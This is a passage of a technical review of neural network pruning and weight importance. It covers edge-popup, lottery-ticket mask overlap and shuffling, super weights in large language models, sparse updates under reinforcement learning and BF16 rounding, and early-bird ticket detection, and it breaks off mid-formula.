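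1. Give every weight a random value, which never changes, and a separate score, which does.
2. In each layer, use only the k percent of weights with the highest scores to compute the output and the loss.
3. Update the scores of all the weights, including the unused ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on new batches. An unused weight whose score rises far enough "pops up" and replaces one in use.

For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, the update is

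new score = old score − learning rate × (slope of the loss with respect to v's input) × (u's output) × w

Suppose u outputs 2 and w is 0.3, so the connection adds 0.6 to v's input. If the slope of the loss with respect to v's input is −0.5, a larger input would lower the loss, so the connection is useful. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection's score rises by 0.03.

The slope times u's output is the gradient g for the weight w, so each step adds −g × w, scaled by the learning rate, to the score. The quantity −g × w is the first term of the Taylor estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed. An edge-popup score is therefore close to a signed running total of gradient × weight. In some federated learning methods, clients vote on rankings of this kind.

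The top-k selection has no useful gradient, because a small change in one score usually doesn't change the selection. Edge-popup therefore ignores the selection when it computes the updates. Ramanujan and colleagues justify this by showing that when one connection replaces another, the loss on that batch falls, as long as the loss is smooth enough. A swap happens only if the new connection's score has risen by more than the old one's, which means that the swap lowers the loss to a first-order approximation. The result doesn't guarantee that the loss falls on other batches.

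On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible subnetworks peaks at 50%. With 100 weights, there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 but only about 10¹³ ways to keep 10. A wide enough Conv-6 contained an untrained subnetwork as accurate as the trained full network. Widening the original network improved accuracy even when the subnetwork's size stayed fixed, so the gain came from having more weights to choose from.

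On ImageNet, edge-popup found an untrained subnetwork of a Wide ResNet-50 that reached 73.3% accuracy with 20.6 million weights. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights is equally accurate, though the trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. The result also depends on the distribution of the random weights. With normally distributed weights instead of signed constants, edge-popup reached only 68.0%. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) reports that edge-popup's average accuracy was noticeably below that of ordinary training in all of its tests, which included toy datasets.

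### Why a large random network contains good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues give a counting argument. If a subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good trained network, the chance that none of S subnetworks is close enough is about (1 − q)^S. S grows so fast with the network's width that this chance soon becomes negligible. But the calculation treats subnetworks as independent draws even though they share most of their weights, so it motivates the conclusion without proving it.

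Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that for any target network with bounded weights and any error tolerance, a large enough random network contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output is within that tolerance of the target's for every bounded input. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that other researchers have since proved versions for convolutional networks.

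A simplified case shows why this is plausible. Suppose the target network has a connection of strength 0.6, and the random network has 1,000 parallel routes in its place, each with a random strength between −1 and 1. Each route has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of 0.6. The chance that none of them is that close is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Pruning all but one route that is that close reproduces the connection to within 0.01.

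On average, ten of the 1,000 routes fit, and any one of them would work. A network large enough to almost certainly contain one good subnetwork will therefore usually contain many.

Malach and colleagues' analysis of pruning whole neurons contains an even more direct case, a lemma about an average over k terms, such as the contributions of k neurons. If each term is kept with probability p and the kept terms are scaled up by 1/p, the error in the average is at most proportional to 1/(p√k). Quadrupling the number of terms halves this bound, so in a very wide layer almost any random subset gives nearly the same average.

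These statements apply to random networks with a huge surplus of weights. A trained network could still depend on particular weights, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### How much good masks overlap

Comparing two masks is informative only if it is clear what differed between the runs. For example, *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) compares LeNet masks from rewinding with masks from fine-tuning, using the same seeds and pruning technique for both. Any difference in the masks therefore comes from what happens to the surviving weights between rounds.

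Vandersmissen and Oramas varied only the importance score. They trained a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, from the same initial weights and with all the randomness fixed. The first score was a weight's magnitude, the second was that magnitude divided by the total for its layer, and the third was the same ratio computed with squared magnitudes. With 96.5% of the weights removed, the three tickets reached 48.7% to 49.8% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for the full network.

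Yet the tickets shared only 9.34% of their connections. Two random masks of this size would share about 3.5%, and three about 0.1%, so the overlap is small but above chance. Some of the excess arises because all three scores lead to less pruning in the same layers.

The low overlap is surprising because the three scores rank the weights within each layer identically and differ only in how they compare weights across layers. By the later rounds, the layer proportions had also become fairly similar. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from retraining, which reordered the weights differently in each run after the first masks diverged.

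The shared connections were concentrated in the first few layers and the last one, and made up 69% of the surviving connections in the first convolutional layer. On average, they varied less from round to round and changed sign less often than the others. To find out whether this shared core depends on the rest of the network, Vandersmissen and Oramas kept its initial values, redrew all the other weights and pruned again. Core connections in the final layer survived more than five times as often as expected by chance. Those in the early convolutional layers survived 8.5% to 70% more often than expected by chance, and there was little effect in the shortcut connections.

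They conclude that these connections are more likely to end up in a ticket because of their own initial values. That may be right, but it needn't mean that the connections do anything special. If they start out large, they may tend to stay large.

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, kept the pruning rule fixed and varied the randomness of training. They ran iterative pruning five times from each of five random initializations, using a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Masks from the same initial weights overlapped about as much as random masks would. In most layers, the rank correlation between initial weights and the weights in the tickets was scattered around zero.

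When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness, the overlap rose well above chance. In two middle layers of the Fashion-MNIST network, it was about 30% to 40%, compared with an expected 10% or so. The rank correlations were above 0.65 in every layer of that network but below 0.2 in most layers of the ResNet-18. Some of the overlap was unrelated to the task, since networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST from the same initial weights also shared more connections than expected in certain layers.

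The chance-level overlap calls for some caution because, at the pruning levels in this comparison, the small networks had already begun to lose accuracy, so not all of their masks were winning tickets. The ResNet-18 had not lost accuracy, though, and its masks overlapped no more than those of the small networks. The finding also seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result that initially large weights tend to stay large at a low learning rate, which would make masks from the same initialization overlap more than chance. The amount of overlap probably depends on the training settings.

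Grosse and Backes also argue that their tickets are not the same network with its neurons renumbered, because no two gave identical outputs. This rules out exact copies, but two tickets could still share many neurons that are numbered differently.

### Shuffling a mask within each layer

If several different subsets work, perhaps any subset would. Kuhn and colleagues tested this directly by shuffling a mask at random within each layer, so that 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 might become 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If accuracy stays the same, only the number of weights kept in each layer matters.

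Two papers from September 2020 ran this test on methods that prune before training. SNIP ranks weights by |gradient × weight|. GraSP removes the weights that most reduce gradient flow. SynFlow uses no data, and its score is similar to Gonon and colleagues' path-based score. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested all three, along with pruning by initial magnitude. Shuffling left accuracy unchanged or improved it for every method.

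Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found the same for SNIP and GraSP on a ResNet-32 and a VGG-19, and for lottery tickets reset to their initial values after one-shot or iterative pruning. They then chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, and trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. These masks were about as good as masks chosen using the real data, except for the iteratively pruned tickets on VGG-19.

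If only the layer proportions matter, a simple formula should work as well as the ranking. Su and colleagues used a formula that keeps a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers, and chose the weights within each layer at random. With 98% of ResNet-32's weights removed, this method reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for the lottery ticket, 87.9% for SNIP and 89.2% for GraSP. Keeping the same share of every layer gave 86.5%. In VGG-19 at the same sparsity, the formula gave 92.5%, while the one-shot lottery ticket did no better than random guessing, which happens when pruning leaves a layer with few or no weights.

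Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling the mask does lower accuracy when pruning happens after training, with the mask based on the trained magnitudes and the surviving weights keeping their trained values. When they applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning partway through training, the subnetworks were better than those found at initialization, and shuffling harmed them too. The insensitivity to shuffling therefore comes from pruning at initialization, not from the scores themselves.

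| Mask | Starting values of surviving weights | Effect of shuffling within layers |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or magnitude, before training | Initial | None, or a slight gain |
| Magnitude after training (ResNet-32, VGG-19) | Initial | None |
| SNIP, SynFlow or magnitude, partway through training | Partly trained | Lower accuracy |
| Magnitude after training | Trained | Lower accuracy |

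Su and colleagues also examined learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights and restarts the learning-rate schedule. They kept the mask fixed and shuffled the surviving weights' values within each layer. With 95% of ResNet-32's weights removed, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3%, the level of an ordinary ticket reset to initialization. This shows that the trained values matter, but it is weaker evidence about the positions in the mask.

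Most of the subnetworks that keep their accuracy when their masks are shuffled are also not very good. SNIP and SynFlow matched the full VGG-16 with up to 59% of its weights removed, while magnitude pruning after training did so with up to 93%. At 95% sparsity, Su and colleagues' ResNet-32 ticket was more than three points below the full network. Because it was not a winning ticket, its insensitivity to shuffling is weak evidence about the masks of tickets that succeed. Frankle and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may be what limits methods such as SNIP and SynFlow.

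More recent results fit that view. Arora and Teuscher shuffled the masks from their joint search on ResNet-20 and found that accuracy fell, most clearly at high sparsity. Their method keeps roughly the same share of each layer's weights as competing methods do, so its advantage must come from which weights it selects. Shuffling also harmed Kuhn and colleagues' vision transformer, so in that model the positions matter even when training starts from the initial values.

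The ranking of weights within a layer thus seems to hold little useful information before training and much more afterwards. Shuffling hurts performance when the chosen subset is better than a typical subset of the same size, but many other good subsets may still exist.

### Tickets as features instead of weights

Different masks could work equally well because they preserve the same thing in different ways. Bebchuk and Shavit explore this possibility in their small networks for logical formulas. Each formula contains clauses, which are groups of four variables that must all be true. For every neuron and clause, they calculate how the neuron responds to the clause's four variables. In a neuron that contributes evidence for a clause, the useful pattern is a positive response to all four.

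The network receives its inputs in mixed form, so each weight affects a neuron's response to many variables. Removing some weights changes the whole set of responses, and different sets of weights can produce the same pattern. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore define a ticket as a set of locations, each a neuron paired with a clause, where the masked initial weights already come close to a useful pattern. They call a mask a "witness" to the ticket if it produces these locations and trains to nearly the full network's accuracy. A ticket may have several witnesses.

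One experiment compared random masks with masks chosen by a score like Optimal Brain Surgeon's, keeping half of the first-layer weights in networks with 32 hidden neurons. With either kind of mask, about 37% of all locations started close to a useful pattern. Among locations that had a correct pattern after training, however, 69% had started close with the chosen masks, compared with 55% with the random ones. The chosen masks therefore put promising patterns in better places without creating more of them. They also led to higher accuracy, 76.7% against 73.6%.

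Retraining often rebuilds a pattern on a different neuron, so a good ticket need not match the full network neuron by neuron. A mask's overlap with the trained network's mask was also a poor guide to its quality. In many settings, masks chosen for how close their locations were to useful patterns did better than masks of the largest initial weights, even though they overlapped less with the trained network's mask. A ranking of weights could therefore change considerably while the network kept computing the same features.

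How much the choice of mask matters also depends on the network's size. When Bebchuk and Shavit removed 75% of the first-layer weights from a network with 16 hidden neurons, accuracy depended visibly on the rule used to select the weights. With 256 hidden neurons, every rule they tried gave nearly perfect accuracy.

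## How unequal importance is in large language models

Pruning experiments on image classifiers measure how much groups of weights matter, usually after the remaining weights are retrained. Large language models allow a more direct test. In some of them, setting one weight out of billions to zero leaves the model unable to write a coherent sentence.

That result concerns only one kind of inequality. Weights differ in size, in how much damage removing them does while the other weights stay fixed, and in how far training moves them. These three measures can rank weights differently. For example, a weight can be indispensable without being among the largest, and fine-tuning can leave it unchanged.

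### Super weights

Language models are transformers, stacks of layers that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden state twice, first with attention, which draws on other tokens, and then with a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The last weight matrix in that block, the down-projection, produces the numbers that the block adds to the hidden state.

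Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found individual weights in down-projections that they call super weights. One measure of the damage from removing them is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Llama-7B has one super weight:

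| Llama-7B | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight. Removing the super weight raises the loss by about 5.4, compared with about 0.07 for removing the 7,000. The effect of the super weight is therefore more than 500,000 times the average effect per weight in the larger group, a difference that a ranking by magnitude would not reveal.

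To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model and look for a down-projection with a spike in both its input and its output. Each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. An input of 400 multiplied by a weight of 1.5 gives 600, which can outweigh thousands of small products of mixed sign. The positions of the input and output spikes give the weight's column and row. They set each super weight they find to zero and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly disappeared. Like the Wanda score, the method considers a weight's inputs, so it can find a weight of only moderate size.

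Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights for each of nine models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families, mostly in the first few layers. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports removing known super weights from five models, all of which collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000, and the perplexities of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B diverged to infinity.

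Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and saw almost no effect. They take this as a sign that super weights are not universal. But they chose the weights by magnitude alone, without looking for spikes, so they may have missed super weights in these models. The result is better evidence that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the unaffected models, are larger than those in OLMo-1B.

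Some evidence suggests that newer designs depend less on single weights. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks (the experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. In a company research post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested four such models. All four had activation spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel removed the corresponding weights. Qwen3-MoE had three super weights, each in one of the "super experts" that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical to such models.

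Wesel suggests that most of these models lack super weights because training spreads tokens evenly across the experts, so no single weight can affect every token. Qwen3-MoE's training enforces that balance more loosely. Four models are too few to test this hypothesis.

Wesel also found that some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts. The search can therefore produce false candidates. But when Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes every time.

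### Massive activations

Super weights matter largely because of the activations they produce. An activation is a value that the network computes while processing an input, such as an entry in the hidden state. Researchers had known since 2022 that large models have outlier features, a few dimensions of the hidden state with unusually large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, described a more extreme case, in which a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. These values barely change with the input, so they work like built-in constants that later layers rely on.

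Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, such as the first one in the text. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from the rest of the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the connection to normalization, which rescales the hidden state before each block. Normalization turns a token with a massive activation into a nearly constant vector, which makes an attention sink possible.

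In Llama-7B, removing the super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%. To see how much of the damage this explains, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation by hand. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. The super weight must therefore have other effects too. Without it, the model gives much more probability to common words and punctuation. When a prompt says that summer is hot and leaves the description of winter unfinished, the original model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's first choice is "the", at 9%.

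The super weight is also only one part of the mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single input to that layer's feed-forward block acts as a switch, triggering the massive activation once it passes a threshold. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* instead predicts the sudden growth from a direction defined by the layer's weights as a whole. In all of these accounts, a super weight's importance depends on the weights around it. If training changed the weights that control the switch, the super weight could lose its importance even if its own value stayed the same.

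### How much a model can lose

At the other end of the ranking, many weights seem to contribute very little. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 study that removed the 30–50% of weights smallest in magnitude from pre-trained transformers, without retraining, before performance suddenly collapsed.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which, like SparseGPT, made one-shot pruning more reliable. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared both methods with magnitude pruning, which usually gave the worst perplexity. SparseGPT and Wanda kept perplexity close to the original in most models, but Wanda raised Falcon 7B's from 19.9 to 85.7. Later methods such as F-WANDA refine the score used to choose which weights to remove, but the share that can be removed still depends on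 the model.

It depends even more on the unit of removal. *PIP* (2025) removes whole layers instead of scattered weights. Its results for three models from the OPT family show perplexity rising quickly:

| Model | Unpruned | About 12% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

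The larger models degrade less, but even OPT-6.7B's perplexity more than doubles when 31% of the model is removed. The dispensable weights are evidently spread throughout the network, mixed in with essential ones.

Pruning can also damage particular abilities while raising perplexity only slightly. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) argues that small pre-trained weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks, and that this knowledge is hard to recover through fine-tuning once those weights are pruned.

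One experiment kept the small weights but froze them at their pre-trained values during fine-tuning. On several fairly difficult tasks, including tests of grammar and common sense, freezing up to 70% of the small weights caused no visible drop in performance. Their pre-trained values therefore mattered more than being able to adjust them, although the hardest tasks still needed some adjustment throughout the model. A low ranking doesn't show that a weight is dispensable unless someone has tested the tasks that matter.

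### What reinforcement learning changes

The idea that training moves a few weights far more than the rest is older than the lottery ticket hypothesis. In *Introspection* (2017), Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues tracked weights in small networks learning MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most weights barely moved, while "a very small subset" changed massively, usually by drifting steadily in one direction. The drift was regular enough that a small network trained on past weight histories could predict later values. Setting the weights to these predictions during training reduced the steps needed to reach 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40,000 to about 28,000.

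How many of a language model's parameters change during fine-tuning depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The parameters that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all the weight matrices.

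The exact shares depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. These models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with smaller gaps than that between very small values, so the threshold can miss real changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold proportional to each weight's size and found 36–92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–19% after supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast remains but is less extreme.

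Different runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When they varied the seed, dataset and algorithm together, the overlap was 59.1% of the weights changed in one run and 33.2% of those changed in the other, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs with different data and algorithms and found Jaccard similarities of around 0.58 in one layer, where chance would give about 0.43.

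Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained a model from the start, updating only the weights that had changed during full training. It scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% after full training, and 90.5% of its weights ended at the same values in both runs. Most of this agreement is automatic, because nearly 80% of the weights barely moved in the first run and were frozen in the second. At most a little over half of the trainable weights can have matched.

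They attribute the small number of changes mainly to the data. A model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so learning from them requires little adjustment. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-training method left only about 7% unchanged on unfamiliar data. Some of these comparisons rely on published models, whose other training settings may also differ.

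### Rounding in low-precision arithmetic

Rounding is a simpler explanation. During training, the optimizer usually keeps a precise copy of every weight in FP32, a 32-bit format, while the model runs on a copy rounded to BF16. Neighbouring BF16 values differ by roughly 1/128 of their size, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is usually lost when the weight is rounded.

At a learning rate of 0.000003, the Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about that amount per step. A weight of 0.0005 must change by only about 0.000002 to reach the next BF16 value, so one step may be enough. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

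Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The sizes of the weights alone predicted that 95–98% would not change. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates to a 30-billion-parameter model in four formats:

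| Format | Weights that change in one step |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Almost every weight changes, but the number format determines how many of the changes are visible. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% of BF16 weights showed no visible change from one step to the next in models of up to 671 billion parameters.

Rounding could also explain much of the overlap between runs. Small weights cross the rounding threshold most easily, and the same weights are small at the start of every run. The chance levels above don't account for this, because they treat all weights as equally likely to change.

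Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the effect but deny that it is the cause. They argue that reinforcement learning keeps each step small, and that the structure of the pre-trained model steers these steps away from its most influential weights. As evidence, they rotated or reordered the weights inside certain layers without changing what the model computes. The overlap between runs then fell to chance in those layers only. But rotating or reordering the weights also changes the size of the weight at each position, so the rounding explanation predicts the same result.

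A stronger argument for their view is that the FP32 copy accumulates small changes. Over 1,000 steps, even a weight of 0.02 would cross the threshold many times if it moved steadily in one direction at the usual speed. If it looks unchanged at the end, its updates must have been unusually small or have mostly cancelled out. Rounding therefore explains why 99% of weights look unchanged after one step, but not by itself why so many look unchanged after a whole run. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) likewise attributes the pattern to near-zero updates combined with rounding. The share of unchanged weights also falls as training continues, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026).

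Rounding also affects what the model learns, because the rounded copy generates the answers used for training. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that this copy lagged 50–150 steps behind the precise one. They replaced ordinary rounding with a version that is correct on average and computed the training loss on the same rounded copy. Accuracy improved by more than one percentage point in 18 of 25 paired runs, and by an average of 6.1 points across all 25.

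### How the three inequalities relate

A weight's size only roughly predicts how much harm removing it does. Removing small weights usually does less harm than removing weights at random, which is why magnitude pruning works. But size is an unreliable guide at both ends of the ranking, since thousands of the largest weights in Llama-7B are nearly dispensable and some of the smallest weights in other models matter for hard tasks. A signal based on the top and bottom of the ranking would use these unreliable parts.

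Among weights whose changes during reinforcement learning were large enough to survive rounding, Zhu and colleagues found more small weights and fewer "principal" weights than expected by chance. Principal weights are the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its dominant patterns. A magnitude ranking of BF16 weights can therefore look stable at the top partly because large weights need large updates before their stored values change. BF16 also has only 128 distinct magnitudes between any number and its double, so a ranking of billions of weights contains a huge number of ties.

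The link between **effect when removed** and **change** is the weakest. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This suggests that the very top of the ranking is stable, but it covers only a few weights. Subramanian and colleagues report that super weights stayed stable under LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. That result is little evidence of stability, because they applied LoRA to the attention matrices and left the down-projections, where the super weights are, frozen.

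Important weights can also be bad choices for training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only OLMo-1B's largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this control only once. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that in reinforcement learning, training only the principal weights worked worst, while training the small and non-principal ones, about 70% of the total, closely followed full training.

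The weights that change in ordinary training aren't necessarily the ones that have to change. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of a model's weights by reinforcement learning, at a learning rate 100 times higher than for full training. They tried 20 random selections of weights, which overlapped no more than chance predicts, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Performance dropped sharply when they trained only 0.01% of the weights. In these models, a large change to a weight is therefore weak evidence that the task required that particular weight. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

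The |update × weight| score has a problem when visible changes fall mostly on small weights, because the weights with a large magnitude then tend to have an update of zero. If a server computes the score from BF16 copies taken one step apart, about 99% of the weights have an update of exactly zero and tie for last place, including any super weight whose stored value has not changed.

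## How early the set of largest weights settles

The third premise is that the weights at the top and bottom of an importance ranking stay there during training. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler kind of persistence, which is when the set of weights above a single cutoff stops changing. Their usual aim is to save computation. If the mask at epoch 20 is as good as the mask at epoch 160, they can prune the network without first training it in full.

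### Early-bird tickets

*Drawing early-bird tickets* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines early-bird tickets as good subnetworks that pruning can find early in training. The researchers pruned whole channels (each the output of one filter) and scored each channel by the factor that batch normalization multiplies it by.

1. Train the full network for one epoch.
2. Rank the channels by their scaling factors and draw a mask that removes the lowest p percent.
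3. Compute the mask distance between this mask and the previous epoch's.
4. Stop if the last five distances are all below 0.1. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The pruned network then trains to the end, starting from the weights it has when the search stops.

Haoran You and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and PreResNet-101, a 101-layer ResNet, training each for 160 epochs. They drew masks at several epochs and retrained each pruned network on the same schedule. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracies with half the channels removed.

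| Network, initial learning rate during the search | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 71.11% | 71.07% | 69.14% | 69.74% |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 66.70% | 67.15% | 66.96% | 69.72% |
| PreResNet-101, 0.1 | 71.58% | 72.67% | 72.67% | 71.52% |
| PreResNet-101, 0.01 | 69.68% | 69.69% | 69.79% | 70.96% |

At the higher learning rate, masks from epochs 10 and 20 do at least as well as masks from the end of training. At the lower rate, they do up to three points worse. These results also reflect differences in weights, because by default each pruned network takes both its mask and its weights from the same epoch. On CIFAR-10, the differences between epochs are a few tenths of a point.

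Early-bird training needed 2.2 to 2.4 times less computation than training fully, pruning and retraining. The paper's headline energy saving of 5.8 to 10.7 times comes mostly from doing the arithmetic in 8 bits. For PreResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 with half the channels removed, the most energy-efficient rival method used 2,656 kilojoules, while early-bird training used 1,970 at full precision and an estimated 411 at 8 bits.

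The tickets do less well on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with 30% of its channels removed ended about two points below the full network, and one with 70% removed ended more than five points below. These networks need less compute and perform reasonably well, but they are not winning tickets in the original sense.

### What a small mask distance allows

You et al. also measured the distance between the masks from every pair of epochs. The masks changed quickly for about 10 epochs, then more slowly, and hardly at all after about epoch 80. The paper plots these distances as colours rescaled to the range of each plot, so the plots show when change slowed but not how many channels were still changing.

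The stopping rule is fairly permissive. If each mask keeps half the channels and differs from the previous one at 5% of positions, every comparison passes the 0.1 threshold. But if the changes never reverse, masks ten epochs apart differ at 50% of positions, the same as two random masks. A comparison between neighbouring epochs measures how fast the mask is changing, and a mask can change slowly for a long time. The plots of all pairs suggest that this didn't happen in You and colleagues' networks, but the rule would not have detected it if it had.

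The threshold also means different things at different pruning levels. If two masks each remove 10% of the parameters and differ at 10% of positions, half of the removed set has changed. If they each remove 50%, the same distance means a tenth of the removed set has changed.

### Which channels, or how many?

Haoran You and colleagues retrained some early-bird tickets from new random weights. In a plain network like VGG-16, this makes the channels within a layer interchangeable, so the mask determines only how many channels each layer keeps. With half the channels removed, the reinitialized VGG-16 reached 93.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.26% with inherited weights. On CIFAR-100 it reached 69.66%, against 71.28%. The channel counts therefore account for nearly all of the result on CIFAR-10 and most of it on CIFAR-100.

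Shen, Molchanov and colleagues, in *When to Prune?* (2022), built a stopping rule on the counts alone. They object that the mask distance demands exactly the same neurons each time, when any similar set might do. For two pruned networks that keep n₁ and n₂ neurons in some layer (for them, a neuron is a channel), they define

layer difference = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

and similarity = 1 − the average difference over all layers. The early pruning indicator for an epoch is the average similarity between its pruned network and those of several preceding epochs. Pruning starts once the indicator passes a threshold and is at least as high as in the previous five epochs. The threshold is 0.983 when the ranking uses magnitude and 0.944 when it uses gradient × weight.

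If one layer goes from keeping 60 neurons to 40 and another from 40 to 60, both differences are 0.2 and the similarity is 0.8. If each layer instead keeps 50 neurons both times but none of the same ones, the similarity is 1. The similarity can therefore be 1 even when the ranking within every layer has changed completely.

In ImageNet runs of 90 epochs, the rule started pruning at epoch 11 for a ResNet-34 losing 10% of its filters and at epoch 13 for a ResNet-50 losing 40%. For a ResNet-50 losing half its neurons, Shen and colleagues put the cost of pruning during training at $154, compared with $364 for training, pruning and then fine-tuning. On average, the rule came within 0.13 to 0.16 points of the best epoch found by exhaustive search, but always pruning at epoch 30 did nearly as well, coming within 0.20.

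They also tested whether it matters which neurons are kept. They pruned half the neurons of a ResNet-50 at epoch 10 and trained it to 73.98% accuracy. They then made ten other masks that kept the same number of neurons in each layer but chose different ones. The resulting accuracies differed from the original by only 0.36 points on average. Five masks with different layer counts differed by 0.53 points, but the spread was at least as large as the gap between 0.36 and 0.53. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the layer counts are what matters, and rather better evidence that the particular neurons don't matter much.

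Early pruning succeeds at saving computation partly because it can work even when it keeps the wrong neurons. Its success is therefore poor evidence that it has identified the right ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use rankings as signals.

### Order on either side of the line

Even after a mask has settled completely, the order of the weights above or below the cut-off can still change. For example, if the mask keeps weights A to E and removes F to J, the weights within each group can swap ranks without changing the mask.

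| | Order, largest first | Mask distance from early order | Top two in common | Bottom two in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A B C D E / F G H I J | | | |
| Late, case 1 | E D C B A / J I H G F | 0 | none | none |
| Late, case 2 | A B C D F / E G H I J | 0.2 | both | both |

In case 1, the mask does not change, although the top two and bottom two have both been replaced. In case 2, only E and F swap places at the cutoff, but the mask distance is twice the early-bird threshold. The premise that the ends of the ranking stay the same therefore fails in case 1 and holds in case 2, the opposite of what the mask distance suggests.

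A measure of order avoids the problem. Wang, Dun and colleagues (2022), in *Loft*, ranked the filters in each layer by the overall size of their weights and compared the rankings from different epochs. If the filter in place i moves to place s, it contributes

(1/i) × |ln i − ln s|

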